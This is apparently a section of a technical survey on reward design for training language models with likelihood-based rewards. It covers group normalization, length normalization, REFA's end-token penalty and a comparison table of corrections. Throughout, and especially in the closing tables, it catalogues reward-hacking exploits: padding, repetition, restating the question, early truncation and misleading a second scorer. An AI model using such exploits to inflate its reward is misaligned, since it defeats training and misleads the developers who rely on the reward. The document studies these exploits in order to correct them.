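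Two rewards that rank outputs in the same order can still train the policy differently. A probability and its logarithm, for example, always rank outputs the same way but space them differently. After division by the standard deviation, the four log-likelihoods above give advantages of −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82, and the corresponding probabilities give −1.35, −0.58, 0.96 and 0.96. The second output is neutral when the reward is the log-likelihood, but training discourages it when the reward is the probability.

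### Divisions that only reweight prompts

All outputs for a prompt share the same target text, so dividing the reward by its length multiplies their advantages by the same factor. With a 10-token target, the advantages in the example become −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Prompts with long targets lose influence relative to prompts with short ones, but the ranking of outputs within each prompt doesn't change.

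Dividing by the answer's length no longer changes the weight of each prompt if training also divides by the standard deviation. Yu and colleagues therefore call length normalization redundant for GRPO, the standard algorithm with group-relative advantages. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so length normalization did change the weights in their runs. But with groups of 32 outputs, it changed greedy accuracy by less than one percentage point for both models on both short-answer datasets.

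Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the order and changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ outputs are correct, the update moves the policy toward the correct outputs and away from the incorrect ones, with a strength of

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\ \text{with the division},\qquad \sigma^2\ \text{without it}$$

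*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the division gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided. This is true of single outputs, since one correct output among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct output in an evenly split group. By Bay and Yearick's formula, however, the update for that whole prompt is still smaller than for an evenly split one, 66% as strong with the division and 44% as strong without it. On about 216,000 math problems with known solve rates, they calculate that the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

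*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias, and its variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. For ordinary rewards, the choice may not matter much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the two algorithms on school math problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 updates, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard algorithm. The gap between the algorithms is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

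Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify advantages much more when the reward is a likelihood than when it is a right-or-wrong score. In a group of eight with both right and wrong outputs, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is at least 0.33, so the division can at most triple an advantage. Likelihood rewards can have an arbitrarily small standard deviation, and in the tied group described earlier, the division magnifies the repetitive response's lead about a hundredfold.

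Such ties are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that with eight outputs per prompt, the outputs are all correct or all wrong in 44% of groups on the same math problems. If a trainer added a tiny likelihood bonus to each output's reward and kept the division, the bonus alone would determine the update for those groups.

### Adjustments that change the order

The next table shows several adjustments applied to the same four outputs. All the numbers are invented, and the advantages have not been divided by the standard deviation.

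| Adjustment | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12, −10, −9, −9 | −2, 0, 1, 1 |
| Subtract a baseline of −9.5, then replace negative values with 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Lower any score above −9.5 to −9.5 | −12, −10, −9.5, −9.5 | −1.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Replace any score above −9.5 with −12 | −12, −10, −12, −12 | −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Subtract a baseline of −11 and gains of 0, 0, 2 and 0 on unrelated text | −1, 1, 0, 2 | −1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
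| Subtract a second scorer's log-likelihoods of −12, −12, −9 and −11 | 0, 2, 0, 2 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Subtract 0.02 per token, for lengths of 50, 50, 150 and 50 | −13, −11, −12, −10 | −1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |

A cutoff at zero, as in RLPR, makes the baseline matter. With a baseline of −9.5, the first two outputs tie although the second is better. With a baseline of −8.5, all four would tie and the prompt would have no effect on training. Even with the cutoff, dividing by the standard deviation can still magnify small gains. If three outputs score 0 and the fourth scores 0.01, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73.

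One kind of upper bound, a cap, stops the reward from rising beyond some likelihood, so all outputs above that point earn the same reward. CALIF's ceiling is stricter and gives those outputs no reward. In the fourth row, this leaves the second output as the only one that training favors. When Yoon and colleagues removed the ceiling, the flat bonus worked much like a cap and padding returned, so the stricter bound seems necessary, at least for the one small model they tested.

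Subtracting the gain on unrelated text moves the third output from joint first place to third. The baseline has no effect on this change, since the advantages would be the same without it. At the half weight that Gurung and colleagues chose, the third output would tie with the second. Training their policy still raised the average reward with the subtraction from 0.067 to 0.666 on the test novels.

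With log-likelihood rewards, the ratio of two scorers' likelihoods becomes a difference. Using this difference as the reward removes credit for anything that improves both scorers' predictions equally, such as the third output's effect in the table. Detectors like Binoculars use a similar comparison to correct for a text's subject. A policy can increase the difference by improving the first scorer's predictions or by making the second scorer's predictions worse, which may be easier.

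The length penalty happens to give the same advantages as subtracting unrelated gains, because the third output is also the longest. But a policy could get around the length penalty by writing short generic advice, and around the subtraction by repeating this novel's names at length. A penalty per token also discourages useful detail. At 0.02 per token, a 30-token sentence has to raise the target's log-likelihood by more than 0.6 to increase the reward.

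Whether a subtraction changes the order depends on whether the subtracted term varies with the policy's output. The self-aligned reward of Han and colleagues looks like information gain, but it subtracts the likelihood of the policy's own response without the question, and this differs from response to response. Leaving aside its division by length, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)=\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)$$

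The last term is the same for every response to a question, so before the division by length, the reward ranks responses by how well they predict the question. This explains why restating the question scores so well, although Han and colleagues don't make this argument and a language model's probabilities satisfy the identity only approximately.

### Dividing by the output's own length

The length of the policy's output also varies within a group, so dividing by it changes the order of the outputs, as in the earlier example where the repeated passage ended up ranked above the bare one.

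Many training programs leave the reward unchanged but divide each output's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this partly explains why responses grow during training. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the shorter answer and −0.0025 in the longer one, so the longer answer is penalized less per token. The paper suggests dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length.

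Preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses, may have the opposite problem. SimPO, a widely used version, scores each response by its mean log-likelihood under the policy's current weights and trains the policy to widen the gap between the preferred response's score and the rejected one's.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that a policy can lower the score of rejected responses simply by cutting them short. They conjecture that for some coherent texts, the average uncertainty per token falls as the text gets longer. Measurements with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses, showed this trend. Write $u$ for a rejected response's mean negative log-likelihood per token, $n$ for its length and $L$ for the quantity that training minimizes. Then

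$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial n}>0$$

Both factors on the right are negative. Training reduces $L$ by making rejected responses less predictable, and shorter responses are less predictable per token. If a rejected response averaged −1.2 per token over 400 tokens and −1.5 over its first 100, stopping after 100 would lower its score by 0.3 without the policy having learned what was wrong with the response.

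The same trend has the reverse effect when the reward is mean log-likelihood. Longer text then scores better, which fits the growth in length that Yoon and colleagues and Han and colleagues observed.

The argument about truncation has a gap. The rejected responses in a fixed dataset can't get shorter, so training can change only the probabilities of their tokens, including the token that ends a response. Making a rejected response less probable also makes the policy less likely to stop where that response stopped, which should encourage longer text. The argument is stronger when the policy keeps writing new responses for training.

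REFA adds a penalty for ending early:

$$\lambda\sum_{y}P(\text{end at }|y|)\cdot\max(0,\,n_{\max}-|y|)$$

Here $n_{\max}$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Increasing $\lambda$ made Mistral-7B's responses longer, and a moderate value gave the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO's responses tended to be shorter than REFA's. These results concern average length, so they don't show that poor responses in particular had been cut short. In another experiment, a penalty aimed at a fixed number of tokens moved average length toward that target, but enforcing it strictly lowered the win rates.

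With the full REFA method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 50.7% of its comparisons, against 40.5% reported for SimPO. It is unknown how much of this difference comes from the end-token penalty, because REFA also contrasts several preferred and rejected responses at once.

### Later tests of length normalization

Tests of length normalization from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) adds it to a method that gives more weight to the tokens a model attends to when it judges a response. The method's score compares the response's likelihood under the policy with its likelihood under a frozen copy of the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

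| Benchmark | Without length normalization | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | 58.29 | 55.69 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 60.77 | 62.00 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 52.06 | 44.59 |

Length normalization helped slightly on the measure that corrects for length and hurt on the other three. The normalized run also used a KL strength of 2.0 instead of 0.005, but this is probably not the main cause of these differences. Normalization divides the scores by the response length, so for a typical response of about 360 tokens, 0.005 without normalization corresponds to 1.8 with it.

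*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports that length normalization raised a much smaller, 360-million-parameter model's average accuracy on standard tests but didn't significantly improve its AlpacaEval 2 win rates. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) removes length normalization from SimPO and reports length-adjusted win rates of 30.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 42.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gupta and colleagues list 32.1% and 44.7% for the usual SimPO, which includes normalization. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that normalization helps slightly.

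Normalization also has theoretical support. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes a method that fits a separate scale to each prompt. It proves that if two prompts differ only in how much their response lengths vary, the method gives them different scales when it uses summed log-likelihoods but the same scale when it uses mean log-likelihoods. *InSPO* (2025) still recommends length normalization as crucial protection against length exploits. Win rates and average accuracy don't measure whether length normalization leads policies to cut off poor responses, so none of these results settles that question.

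### Corrections that act on training

Some corrections, such as a KL penalty, change how training uses the likelihood but not the likelihood itself. A KL penalty should discourage gibberish and overly surprising text, but it does little against repetition. Yoon and colleagues tested stronger penalties only with the verifier reward, so their results don't show how a penalty would affect the direct likelihood bonus.

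Updating the scorer changes how later groups of outputs are scored without removing an exploit from the current group. This stopped Zhao and colleagues' smaller policy from adding solved problems, but it did not prevent collapses in other researchers' longer runs.

Combining several scorers can change the order of outputs when the scorers disagree. Suppose a second scorer gives the four outputs −12, −10, −13 and −9. Averaging the two scorers gives −12, −10, −11 and −9, so the third output drops from joint first place to third. If the second scorer shares the first one's weakness, the order stays the same. RLPrompt's gibberish and StealthRL's rewrites transferred well to models not used in training, which suggests that language models share many weaknesses. Combining scorers should help most against tricks that depend on one model's peculiarities, and least against repetition.

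| Correction | What it changes | Exploit it addresses | Exploit it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the prompt and target | nothing within a group | none | every exploit of raw likelihood |
| Division by the target's length | weight of each prompt | none | every exploit of raw likelihood |
| Division by the standard deviation | weight of each prompt | none | tiny gains in nearly tied groups |
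| Division by the output's length | order of outputs | stopping early | repetition and easy added text |
| Baseline with a cutoff at zero | ties among outputs that don't help | deleting reasoning only because it hurts the prediction | small gains from generic text |
| Ceiling with no reward above it | order of outputs | repetition that makes text too predictable | padding that stays below the ceiling |
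| Subtracting the gain on unrelated text | order of outputs | generic advice | making unrelated text harder to predict |
| Subtracting the response's likelihood without the question | order of outputs | repetition | restating the question and stopping |
| Ratio of two scorers | order of outputs | text that is easy for both scorers | misleading the second scorer |
| Penalty per token | order of outputs | padding | short generic text and omitted detail |
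| Penalty for ending early | probability of stopping | premature truncation | padding up to the target length |
| KL penalty | cost of text that the reference model finds improbable | gibberish and overly surprising text | repetition and stock phrases |
| Updating the scorer | scores in later groups | added text that a frozen scorer finds easy | growing confidence in wrong answers |
| Several scorers | order of outputs where the scorers disagree | tricks that work on one model | weaknesses that the models share |
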